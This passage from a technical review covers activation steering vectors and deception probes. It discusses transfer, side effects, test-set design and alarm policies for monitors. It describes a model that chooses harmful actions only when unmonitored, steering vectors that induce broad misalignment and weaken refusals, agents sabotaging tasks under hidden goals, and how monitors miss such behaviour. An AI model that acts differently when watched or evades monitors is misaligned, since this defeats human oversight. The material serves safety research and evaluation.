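Braun and colleagues found two properties of the contrast data that predict steering success across datasets. One is cosine agreement, the average similarity between the steering vector and the individual activation differences:

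agreement = (1/n) Σ (v·dᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖dᵢ‖)

In the example with two contexts, the similarities are 0.86 and −0.32, and the agreement is 0.27. The other property is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the two groups' positions along the direction, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of those positions. Datasets with higher agreement or higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversed questions, and both relationships were statistically significant.

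Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six models and 38 datasets. They compared agreement with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

The denominator sums the variance of the positive and negative activations in every direction, whereas d′ includes only the variance along v. They also tested manifold capacity, which measures how easily a flat boundary can separate the two groups, and intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many dimensions the activation differences effectively occupy. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with steerability across combinations of dataset and layer.

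| Predictor | Pearson correlation, six models | Rank correlation, six models | Pearson, controlling for layer | Pearson, controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.62–0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Cosine agreement | 0.63–0.82 | 0.64–0.81 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47–0.76 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16–0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

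These correlations are strong for such simple measures. With all the models pooled, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variance. The figures that control for layer compare datasets at the same depth in the model, so they are the most useful for deciding whether a behaviour is worth steering. The figures that control for dataset are more useful for choosing a layer.

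Part of the correlation could be a trivial effect of vector length. A longer vector changes the activations more at the same λ, and the signal-to-noise ratio has the vector's squared length in its numerator. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this on the personality datasets and found that the full ratio generally predicted steerability better than squared length alone, with one of the six models as an exception.

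An experiment to find out why the ratio works used artificial activations with a known target direction and many irrelevant features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction. But the irrelevant features had the same distribution in the positive and negative examples, so they acted only as noise. Real contrast data often include other features that differ systematically between the two groups, and these can raise the ratio while making the vector worse.

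The earlier example of theatrical and plain wording shows how large this effect can be. With the concept alone, the vector is (2, 0), the signal-to-noise ratio is 4/4 = 1, and the vector's cosine similarity to the concept direction is 1. When every deceptive example is also theatrical, the vector becomes (2, 6). The signal-to-noise ratio rises to 40/4 = 10, but the cosine similarity falls to 0.32.

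According to Braun, who compared seven prompt types, adding instructions or worked examples made the activation differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better. With some prompt types, ten pairs were enough to produce nearly the same vector as the full data. The pairs in a dataset shared the same contrasting instructions, so some of the agreement may have reflected the instructions rather than the behaviour.

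Another kind of predictor is based on the model's output. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the correct next word. In each of five models, a concept's highest share at any layer correlated with its largest steering effect, with a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 across 24 concepts, such as which continent a place is in.

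That correlation is strong partly because it includes concepts where both the predictor and the steering effect were near zero. Without them, the correlation was 0.50–0.52 in two models and 0.84–0.93 in the other three. The method also applies most directly to behaviours that a single word can express, and most behaviours that matter for safety can't be expressed that way.

Billa's results show why separation isn't enough. A trained probe classified the examples with over 93% accuracy at every layer of a small Gemma model, but steering at the early layers had no effect. The logit lens predictor had failures too. For one concept involving gender, the predictor's value was fairly high at 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to the probability starting at about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. That isn't very convincing, because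 the probability could still have more than doubled.

### Can training activations warn of failure on new inputs?

These predictors each give one value for a whole dataset at a given layer, so they can't identify the inputs on which a vector will backfire. They may not even estimate the number of such inputs well, because it depends on the spread of steerability as well as its mean. If steerability is normally distributed across inputs, the share on which the vector backfires is Φ(−mean/standard deviation). With a mean of 0.5, that share is 16% if the standard deviation is 0.5 and 40% if it is 2. Tan and colleagues found that datasets with higher mean steerability also tended to have a larger spread, though the relationship was noisy.

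A more serious limitation is that a predictor computed from the contrast data has the same value regardless of which inputs the model later receives. Suppose a researcher collects pairs only from the context where the activation difference is (4, 1), so agreement is a perfect 1.0. If users then submit inputs from the context where the difference is (−2, 1), the push is (4, 1)·(−2, 1) = −7, and the vector backfires on every input. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, the training and test questions came from the same datasets, so their correlations don't cover this situation.

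Low agreement or poor separation is therefore a good reason to doubt a steering vector before spending more time on it. High agreement or good separation is much weaker evidence that the vector is safe to use, because narrow or confounded contrast data can also produce it.

A researcher could calculate agreement separately for each new input. For a multiple-choice question, they would run the model once with each answer, take the difference between the activations and compare it with v. This requires knowing which answer shows the target behaviour. With that knowledge, they could instead run the model with and without steering and see which way the answer moves, using no more computation.

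Directly measuring how often a vector backfires doesn't take many examples either. If it backfires on a third of inputs, a random sample of 100 labelled inputs from the intended setting will estimate that share with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

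## Whether steering vectors carry over to new prompts and open-ended tasks

Steering vectors backfired on many questions, even ones from the same source as the contrast data. In practice, the model would receive unfamiliar system prompts and requests, and it would write whole replies instead of choosing between A and B. Researchers may also want to repeat a result on another model. Steering has worked fairly well after small changes to the prompt, but results in free text and on other models are much more mixed.

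### An added instruction in the prompt

Tan and colleagues tested their vectors on prompts with one extra sentence that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. In a dataset about whether a model thinks humans are watching it, the encouraging sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans". The sentence either came before the user's question or replaced the usual system prompt. They tested four shifts:

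| Prompt used to build the vector | Prompt used to test it |
|---|---|
| Usual prompt | User message encourages the behaviour |
| Usual prompt | User message discourages it |
| System prompt encourages the behaviour | User message discourages it |
| System prompt discourages the behaviour | User message encourages it |

Datasets that were easy to steer before the shift mostly stayed easy to steer afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Average steerability fell, especially for Qwen.

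The correlations don't show how much steerability fell. If every vector lost half its effect, the datasets would keep the same order and the correlation would be 1. Tan and colleagues therefore also calculated relative steerability, which compares the transferred vector with one built for the new prompt:

relative steerability = steerability of the transferred vector / steerability of a vector built on the new prompt

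Both slopes are measured on the new prompt. If the transferred vector has a slope of 0.6 and the purpose-built vector has a slope of 1.2, relative steerability is 0.5.

Steering vectors tended to transfer worse across shifts that changed the model's unsteered answers more. The relationship was weak, with rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, so a large change in those answers is only weak evidence that a vector will transfer badly. It is still a problem, as Tan and colleagues note, because people want steering vectors for behaviour that a model doesn't normally show, and that may be where transfer is worst.

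These shifts were also mild, since the questions and the answer format stayed the same. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) changed the subject matter, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-processing research and tested them on political questions, and also did the reverse. The vector moved answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 tests, and the effect was statistically clear in nine. In the nine tests where the vector had clearly worked on its own subject, a median of 46.5% of that effect carried over to the new one.

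This loss did not appear on held-out questions from the original source. Across all the steering settings that Raj selected, the probability of the target answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the held-out ones.

### From multiple choice to free text

A steering vector that makes a model choose the intended multiple-choice answer doesn't necessarily have the same effect on its open-ended answers. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility and asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. When the prompt listed two options, the model chose the one that authorised the change. When the researchers removed the options, it wrote that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

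That is a single example, but their larger test also gave mixed results. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it, and the researchers measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. The myopia vector made both kinds of continuation less likely, and the corrigibility vector had erratic effects. A different method, which shifts selected attention heads towards truthfulness, made true continuations more likely and false ones less likely. Because GPT-4 wrote all the continuations, a fall in both likelihoods could mean that steering made other wordings more likely, so this test can only partly replace reading what the model writes.

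Raj had the models write their own replies to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. The steering settings came from multiple-choice data. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, with no information about whether the reply was steered.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
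| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering worked as intended in both directions only for sycophancy. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it didn't increase them. Both adding and subtracting the hallucination vector increased hallucination.

Steering in either direction may have damaged the replies, which could explain the hallucination result. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces nonsense, which a judge can mistake for hallucination. Raj removed 12 of the 288 sets of replies because at least one reply never ended, but garbled replies that did end would have stayed in. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings, so it's hard to tell how much hallucination actually rose.

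Steering can also cause more unintended changes when the model writes free text. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), vectors for grammatical tense and aspect sometimes changed the topic as well. The semantic similarity score between steered and unsteered outputs was 0.77 when the model rewrote a sentence in another tense, but 0.56 when it wrote a sentence of its choice. The measures of successful steering didn't capture this difference.

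Steering vectors built from free text can also weaken on new tasks. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing styles from answers to short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. They then used the vectors to steer two models as they wrote summaries and emails. Many styles weakened, particularly in summaries. Second-person narration and headed sections carried over poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet became stronger. Both settings used free text, so the answer format can't explain the losses. However, different judges scored the two settings on different scales, which may account for some of the apparent change.

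### Prompting and fine-tuning as comparisons

Even when a steering vector works in free text, a simple instruction may work better. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues gave models everyday requests and tried to make each reply include an unrelated concept. A judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low, so a vector can't score well by making the model talk only about the concept.

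| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains small changes to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to both detect and steer | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |

The trained direction scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, so part of the gap comes from how researchers find the vector. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make a similar point in *Steering LLMs?* about sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features. These features did badly in the original benchmark. When the researchers selected and labelled them with a better procedure, the features came close to LoRA, though LoRA still scored well below prompting.

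*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for the difference of means, but only for broad targets. Its benchmark specifies each target at three levels. For autonomy, the model should express autonomy in general at the first level, describe decisions as self-made at the second, and use the word "self-authored" at the third. The table gives harmonic means out of 4 for personality targets on Gemma 2 9B.

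| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference of means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Trained steering vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

The difference of means matched prompting on the first two levels and had no effect on the third. Results on the other two models were similar.

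The choice of test requests may explain much of the disagreement with AxBench. Xu and colleagues wrote questions for each target and used some to build the vector and others to test it, so the test questions already gave the model an opportunity to show the trait. AxBench used general requests unrelated to the concept. The two benchmarks also differ in their concepts and judges, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the requests. But the explanation fits the other evidence that a vector does best on requests like those in its contrast data.

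### The same method on other models

A steering vector is specific to one model, because another model's activations have different meanings and often a different length. To repeat a result on another model, researchers normally build a new vector with the same method.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of this kind, covering up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of its methods insert a vector that should make the model do a task without worked examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and a task vector is a whole activation copied from such a prompt. The 11 tasks included giving antonyms, naming capital cities and translating words.

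The table shows how often each method recovered a given share of the accuracy that the same model reached with five examples.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% of model–task pairs | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Searching for better settings helped a lot, but in about a quarter of cases function vectors still failed to recover half of the accuracy. The third method, DoLa, compares a model's predictions at different layers to favour factual answers. It clearly helped the first Llama model, on which its developers had tested it, but made little difference to most of the others and lowered some scores.

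None of these methods uses contrast data for a safety-relevant behaviour, so we can't infer from the percentages how often an honesty vector would work. But they show that success on a few models is weak evidence about the rest. In Tan and colleagues' tests of vectors built from contrast data, the correlation in steerability between the two main models fell from 0.77 to 0.59 when the prompts changed.

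Researchers also have to find the best layer again for each model. In Raj's tests, it was about 35–52% of the way through three of the models and 63–70% of the way through Qwen2.5. A researcher who used Llama's best layer on Qwen could wrongly conclude that the behaviour was hard to steer.

### Vectors optimised on a single example

Contrast data may be impossible to collect for a model that behaves well whenever researchers are observing it. The blog post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* instead uses gradient descent on one prompt to find a vector that makes a chosen response more or less likely. It then tests whether the same vector changes behaviour on other prompts.

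Their main test used a model organism from a collection called Poser. The model chooses between a harmful and a harmless action, and picks the harmful one only if the scenario implies that nobody is monitoring it. Each vector came from one monitored scenario, in which the model behaved well. The best vector had these effects:

| Change to the activations | Model's original choice | Choices that flipped |
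|---|---|---|
| Vector added | Harmless | 93.4% |
| Vector subtracted | Harmful | 83.4% |
| Vector subtracted | Harmless | 1.1% |
| Vector added | Harmful | 15.9% |

A good vector should flip most choices in the first two rows and few in the last two. The second row is the most impressive because a vector derived from a monitored scenario suppressed harmful choices in unmonitored ones. Poser had tried contrastive activation addition using only harmless behaviour, but both adding and subtracting the resulting vector produced harmful choices.

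These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of several vectors on one model, although the typical longer vector also did well. The model had only two possible answers, and the researchers knew which was harmful. An auditor who doesn't know a model's hidden behaviour would first have to guess which response to optimise for.

Results also depended heavily on which training example was used. In a separate experiment on refusals, the best of 24 vectors changed the model's behaviour on 96.9% of test requests, but only three exceeded 70%. The post suggests checking each vector on a few validation examples, which seems necessary given this much variation.

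Prompting often works well for ordinary purposes, as the post acknowledges. The post cites a report by Alex Turner's group in which optimised vectors no longer beat prompting on a truthfulness test for Gemini. Its argument for steering is that a deceptive model might ignore an instruction to be honest. This is reasonable, but average scores on cooperative models can't show whether it is right. The Poser result gives it some support, though the researchers didn't test whether prompting could also suppress the harmful choices.

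### A narrow vector with broad effects

A steering vector can also affect behaviour that nobody intended to change. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, and they tested whether a steering vector taken from such a model has the same effect.

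They fine-tuned each model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same coding requests, without any answers. The steering vector at each layer was the average difference between the two models' activations:

v = mean(fine-tuned model) − mean(original model)

The text was the same for both models, so the difference reflects what fine-tuning changed. The researchers added a multiple of v to the original model's activations at several layers while it processed a prompt and began its reply.

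The test prompts were 613 harmful requests from the benchmarks StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, on subjects such as fraud and disinformation. A response counted as misaligned only if a judge found it both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original: StrongREJECT / HEx-PHI | Fine-tuned | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% / 0.3% | 11.5% / 21.7% | 18.2% / 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% / 0.0% | 13.4% / 26.3% | 19.8% / 39.7% |
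| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% / 0.0% | 19.8% / 28.7% | 23.3% / 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% / 4.3% | 21.7% / 32.7% | 57.5% / 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% / 2.7% | 1.9% / 6.7% | 11.2% / 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% / 4.3% | 0.6% / 8.0% | 20.5% / 34.0% |

Steering produced more harmful responses than fine-tuning in every comparison. On Qwen3.5-27B, a control vector built the same way from secure code produced no harmful responses, and nearly all the responses were coherent. This suggests that the harm depended on the content of the training data and didn't result just from disturbing the activations. But fine-tuning on secure code produced harmful responses to 9.9% and 15.0% of the requests, so a vector of this kind doesn't reproduce everything that fine-tuning changes.

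The coherence requirement also affects how the misalignment rate should be read. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate rose to 37.4% at a moderate steering strength and fell to zero at twice that strength. Only 4 of the 313 responses at the higher strength were still coherent, so the drop to zero doesn't show that the model had become safe again.

"Broad misalignment" may be too strong a description of these results. The tests cover many subjects, but they all measure compliance with harmful requests. The vector might only weaken refusals, without giving the model harmful aims that would show up in ordinary conversation. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work that distinguishes emergent misalignment from a jailbreak for roughly this reason.

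A test limited to the target behaviour would miss the problem in either case. Suppose one activation number controls insecure coding, another controls refusal of harmful requests, and the steering vector is (2, −3). A test with only coding requests would detect the effect on insecure coding but not the effect on refusals, because nothing in the test calls for a refusal. The vector would seem to affect only coding, even though its larger effect was on refusals.

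Steering vectors with harmless aims can make a model easier to jailbreak. Cao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xiong and colleagues in which vectors meant to reduce needless refusals, or to make a model follow formats such as JSON, had this effect.

Testing how steering affects a few abilities doesn't rule out damage to others. Raj selected steering strengths that appeared to lower scores by at most 3 percentage points on any of three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. At those strengths, accuracy on a set of only 64 mathematics problems fell by an average of 10 points. With so few problems, the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, so the average is more informative than any single result.

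Comparing vectors doesn't predict side effects well either. Raj steered each of seven behaviours and measured the effect on the other six. The cosine similarity between two behaviours' vectors weakly predicted the direction of the side effect (rank correlation 0.29), but its absolute value was almost uncorrelated with the size (0.04).

### Conditions under which steering has held up

Steering vectors have carried over best when they already worked well on data like that used to build them and the model's unsteered behaviour was similar on the new prompts. In open-ended text, steering has worked better for broad traits than for exact wording, probably because a constant vector affects the whole reply, while a particular word belongs in one place. Success has also depended on choosing the layer and strength for each model, and on keeping the strength low enough for the text to stay coherent.

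Better methods may relax some of these conditions. *Where to Steer* (2026) chooses which layer to steer for each input. This method outperformed fixed-layer steering on open-ended tests of truthfulness and safety, including when the prompts differed from the training data. A judge found no meaningful loss of fluency or coherence.

A steering vector can carry over even when the model behaves differently after the shift. In the Poser experiment, the model made opposite choices in monitored and unmonitored scenarios, yet a vector from one kind of scenario worked in the other. Fine-tuning had taught that model to switch between two fixed kinds of choice, which may have produced an unusually simple direction. It isn't known whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would have such a direction.

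## Building a test set that differs from the contrast data

Many failures of probes and steering vectors appeared only when a test changed something that the contrast data had kept constant, such as the instruction or the answer format. A researcher can therefore find many flaws in a plan before running any experiment by listing what the contrast data keep constant, deciding which of those things will vary in use, and checking that the test set varies them too.

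### Ways a test set can differ

| What changes | Example of a changed test | Mistaken conclusion it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction wording | The prompt gives a reason to lie instead of asking for "a deceptive person" | The probe detects lying, when it detects one kind of instruction |
| Answer format | Free text instead of a choice between A and B | The vector changes behaviour, when it changes which letter the model picks |
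| Topic | Questions about medicine after training on geography | The probe detects harm or deception, when it detects a subject |
| Length | One false sentence in a very long transcript | A threshold that works on short replies will work on long ones |
| Who wrote the text | Replies by the model under study instead of inserted statements | The probe reads the model's own deception, when it reads a reaction to someone else's text |
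| What leads to the lie | Pressure or fine-tuning instead of an instruction | Success on instructed lies extends to lies that nobody asked for |
| Model version | The same model after fine-tuning | A score for one version holds for the next |

If a test changes several of these things at once and the probe fails, the researcher won't know which change caused the failure. But changing one thing at a time can miss failures that occur only when two changes are combined, such as a lie that is both unprompted and buried in a long transcript. Seven changes, each either made or not, give 128 combinations, which is too many for most projects to test. A reasonable compromise is to test each change alone, then test the combination closest to the intended use.

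It also helps to swap the training and test sets and repeat the test. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes training probes on instructed lies and on spontaneous ones, then testing each probe on the other kind. If only the probe trained on spontaneous lies transferred, the instructed lies would be the weaker training data. If neither probe transferred, the two kinds of lies might share no useful direction.

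### Crossing deception with style

A crossed design includes every combination of the target concept and a feature that might stand in for it. For deception and role-play, it needs four kinds of reply:

- a plain, correct answer
- a correct answer from a character, such as a pirate who names the right capital city
- a plainly worded lie
- a lie from a character

Instruction-pair data usually resemble only the first and last of these. The earlier two-feature example shows what the other two add. There, deception shifted one number by 1 in either direction, theatrical wording shifted another by 3, and the learned direction was (1, 3). Its AUROC depends on which lies the researcher compares with which honest replies:

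| Lies | Honest replies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Theatrical | Plain | 1.00 |
| Plain | Plain | 0.67 |
| Theatrical | Theatrical | 0.67 |
| Plain | Theatrical | 0.0002 |

If the four kinds of reply are equally common, the overall AUROC is the average of these values, about 0.59. Reporting only that average would suggest a weak probe and hide the fact that it is nearly perfect on one comparison and almost completely inverted on another, so the researcher should report every comparison separately.

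Lying is harder to separate from the instruction to lie, because a model usually does what the prompt says. EleutherAI partly solved this for its competition probe by using only examples in which the model had been told to lie. The direction ran from the cases where the model stayed honest to the cases where it lied. Since the instruction was present in both, the probe couldn't use it to tell them apart. The questions also need matching, because the model may have stayed honest mainly on particular kinds of question.

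*Telling FIBS* pairs honest and dishonest answers with true and false replies to a follow-up question. After each answer, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the researchers insert "Yes" or "No" as the reply. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a dishonest one, and "No" is the reverse. If all four combinations are equally common, neither whether the first answer was honest nor whether the reply is "Yes" or "No" predicts, on its own, whether the reply is false. The researchers also added text from other sources to the groups of examples that models had written, so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a cue.

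Honest examples should also include actions that look suspicious. Schwarz's pairs of harmful and harmless requests did this by keeping the topic the same. The agent benchmark BashArena does it with system-administration tasks, which an agent performs either honestly or while pursuing a hidden harmful goal. One such goal is to disable a firewall, but *Telling FIBS* found that each of three agents also read or edited the firewall's list of allowed addresses in 428 to 489 of its roughly 627 honest runs. A monitor that flagged every firewall command would therefore rightly do badly on this test.

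### Holding out whole families

A random split puts examples from the same source into both the training and test data. It's better to hold out a whole family, meaning all examples that share a source, template or system prompt. Fomin merged two attack datasets into one family because both used the same system prompts for password protection. Treating them as separate families would have put near-copies of the test prompts in the training data.

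Fomin also found that a classifier could identify which of 18 datasets an example came from 89% of the time, using only the activations. In datasets that contain only one class, knowing the dataset reveals the label. But even on five datasets with mixed classes, label accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower when the test dataset was absent from training.

Every held-out family needs both classes, because AUROC compares positives with negatives. *Latent Undertow* (2026) held out each of 29 datasets in turn, but only seven contained both harmful and harmless prompts. On those seven, the best type of probe had a mean AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 on data from sources used in training. On the other 22, the paper could measure only how many examples fell on the right side of a threshold.

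Retraining without each family can also reveal which features depend on a single source. Fomin compares a feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after removing dataset i:

retention = minimum over i of (weight without dataset i / weight with all datasets)

If a feature's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and the feature probably served to identify that dataset. By this measure, 28–44% of the most important features were shortcuts, depending on the model. High retention is weaker evidence that a feature is not a shortcut, because a misleading cue in every dataset would also have a stable weight.

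Published splits need checking too. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found that 207 of the 969 test requests in a dataset for predicting model refusals also appeared in the official training set. Removing them showed that the overlap hadn't inflated the probe's AUROC, which was 0.934 on all the test requests and 0.942 on the remaining ones.

Data used to choose a layer or a prompt also can't serve as test data, so those choices need their own families. Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors on 10 honest and 10 lie-inducing prompts and tested them on 64 others of each kind. Holding families out of training may reduce performance only slightly. In *Telling FIBS*, varying the number of families while keeping at least 15,000 training examples changed average AUROC on an agent benchmark by no more than 0.015.

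### Comparing the probe with simpler methods

A high score for a probe means little if a much simpler detector scores about as high. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), probes for harmful requests reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on familiar data. A classifier that only weighted the words in the request reached 0.96–0.98, so that test set could hardly show whether activations were useful.

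The obvious comparison is a judge model that reads only the text. Researchers should say whether the judge is also given the chain of thought, because this can determine the result. Cooney and colleagues' judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.52–0.60 on four older models that don't reason in writing before they answer. It scored at least 0.85 on all the other models except one, where it scored 0.74. Beating a judge only when it isn't given the reasoning is a narrower result, but a probe that does so may still be valuable, since future models may not reason in readable text.

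The model's own behaviour is another easy comparison. For lies, the researcher can ask the model whether its reply was true and use the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For harmful requests, the researcher can count refusals. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, the typical model refused 32% of reworded harmful requests and 4.5% of reworded harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, Latent Guard, a monitor that reads activations, caught 23% of the harmful requests. Latent Guard did worse than refusals in 13 models and better in none.

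Comparisons like this should hold detectors to the same false-positive rate, since similar AUROCs can hide a large difference. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of agents with hidden side tasks, the best probe in *Telling FIBS* had an AUROC of 0.987 and the strongest text monitor had 0.977. But on the largest Qwen model that the researchers ran as an agent, at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe's detection rate for steps after the sabotage began was 25–28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on the model Kimi K3, across SHADE-Arena and BashArena.

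A probe trained on the target data answers a different question, which is whether a usable signal exists there at all. Yoo and Skapars trained such probes on insider trading and sandbagging and tested them by cross-validation, next to probes trained on role-play. There are three results to look out for:

| Probe from contrast data | Probe trained on target data | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | The activations separate the classes, but the contrast data gave the wrong direction |
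| Poor | Poor | The layer, the tokens or the labels may be wrong, or a linear probe may not be enough |
| Good | Good | The probe transfers, if simpler methods don't do as well |

The target-trained probe has labels that a deployed monitor would lack, so it isn't a fair comparison. It can also learn shortcuts in the target data, so a good score in the first row needs the same checks as any other. If a word-counting classifier does just as well, the probe may be detecting only wording.

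*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) proposes a stricter control. The researchers copy a whole conversation into a single user message, with tags marking who wrote each part, and train a separate monitor on the activations from this copy. The words are the same, but the model reads the conversation instead of taking part in it. If both monitors do equally well, the comparison gives no evidence that the original activations contain anything beyond what a model can work out by reading the text.

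### Identical replies that still leak the label

A text-only judge can sometimes infer the label even when the replies are identical. In EleutherAI's test with 120 identical "I don't know" replies, judges reached AUROCs of 0.66–0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to guess which questions Gemma could answer. Two checks support this explanation. When EleutherAI compared only questions a judge could answer, or only questions it couldn't, the judge's performance was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Judges were also at chance when a model denied something about itself, where there was no outside fact to check.

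The same leak could mislead someone testing a probe. A probe that detects familiar subjects would score high on false denials, because the model knows those answers, and low on true denials, so it would look like a lie detector. Adding correct answers to the familiar questions would expose the mistake, because the probe would score those honest answers high too.

Another remedy is to keep the question and reply the same and change the model. *Telling FIBS* compared two model organisms that deny having the same hidden goal, though only one was trained to have it. A separate copy of the probe for each organism distinguished the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A text-only judge can't do this, because the text is the same. But the organisms also differ in their training, and one probe's scores might be higher for reasons unrelated to lying. The researcher could check this by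 also asking both organisms about a goal that only the second one has, so that each tells one lie and one truth.

### What to measure when testing a steering vector

A steering test has to report the effect on each input and the share reversed, because an average can hide reversals. For multiple-choice questions, Braun measures the effect as the change in the logit difference between the target answer and the other one. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses slopes for individual prompts in much the same way and tests whether their average differs from zero:

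t = average slope / (standard deviation of slopes / √number of prompts)

Suppose that 100 prompts have an average slope of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The t-statistic is then 2, which most researchers would call significant. But if the slopes are normally distributed, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on 42% of prompts. The test therefore needs both the average slope and the share of prompts on which the effect is reversed.

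In free text, the share of prompts on which steering backfires needs a baseline. Two unsteered replies to the same prompt usually differ a little, so a vector with no effect would seem to backfire about half the time. The researcher should generate several replies per prompt and compare steered with unsteered replies, then compare two sets of unsteered replies in the same way. The vector's effect is whatever exceeds the difference between the unsteered sets.

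A control vector helps separate the effect of the concept from the disturbance caused by adding any vector to the model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, made one by randomly dividing the training examples into two groups and taking the difference between the groups' means. This vector comes from the same text and method as the real one but is not systematically related to the concept. The two vectors should also have the same length for a fair comparison, since a longer vector disturbs the model more.

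Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma models and measured side effects, including those on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, refusals, social bias and truthfulness. Any method that altered activations and brought out the target concept more strongly than a written prompt also caused larger side effects overall. With prompts in other languages, the target effect often persisted, but relevance and fluency tended to suffer more than in English. A researcher who checks for side effects only on familiar prompts could therefore underestimate them.

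Apparent side effects can also be noise. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* scores every reply on 67 behaviours, so at the usual 5% level about three would look significant even if the vector changed nothing. The researchers therefore measured the effects again on separate sets of prompts to check that they replicated.

Examining the contrast data can't replace this testing. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) studied 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the gap separating positive and negative examples and how strongly the steered replies showed the behaviour. Braun and colleagues found that separation did predict steering, but they divided the gap by the variation within each group and tested multiple-choice answers. Because separation predicted steering in only one of these settings, it can suggest which vectors to test first.

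### From a score to an alarm

A deployed monitor needs what Gao calls an alarm policy: a score, a rule for combining scores, and a threshold for acting on them. Most alarms will be false when deception is rare, as the earlier calculation for the Apollo probe showed. If 100 of a million steps are deceptive, a probe with 95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate gives 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones.

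For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 honest steps. Having a judge review every flagged step is more practical. If the judge keeps 90% of the real cases and dismisses 99% of the false alarms, 86 real cases and 100 false alarms remain. This assumes that the judge doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe, which the researcher would have to test.

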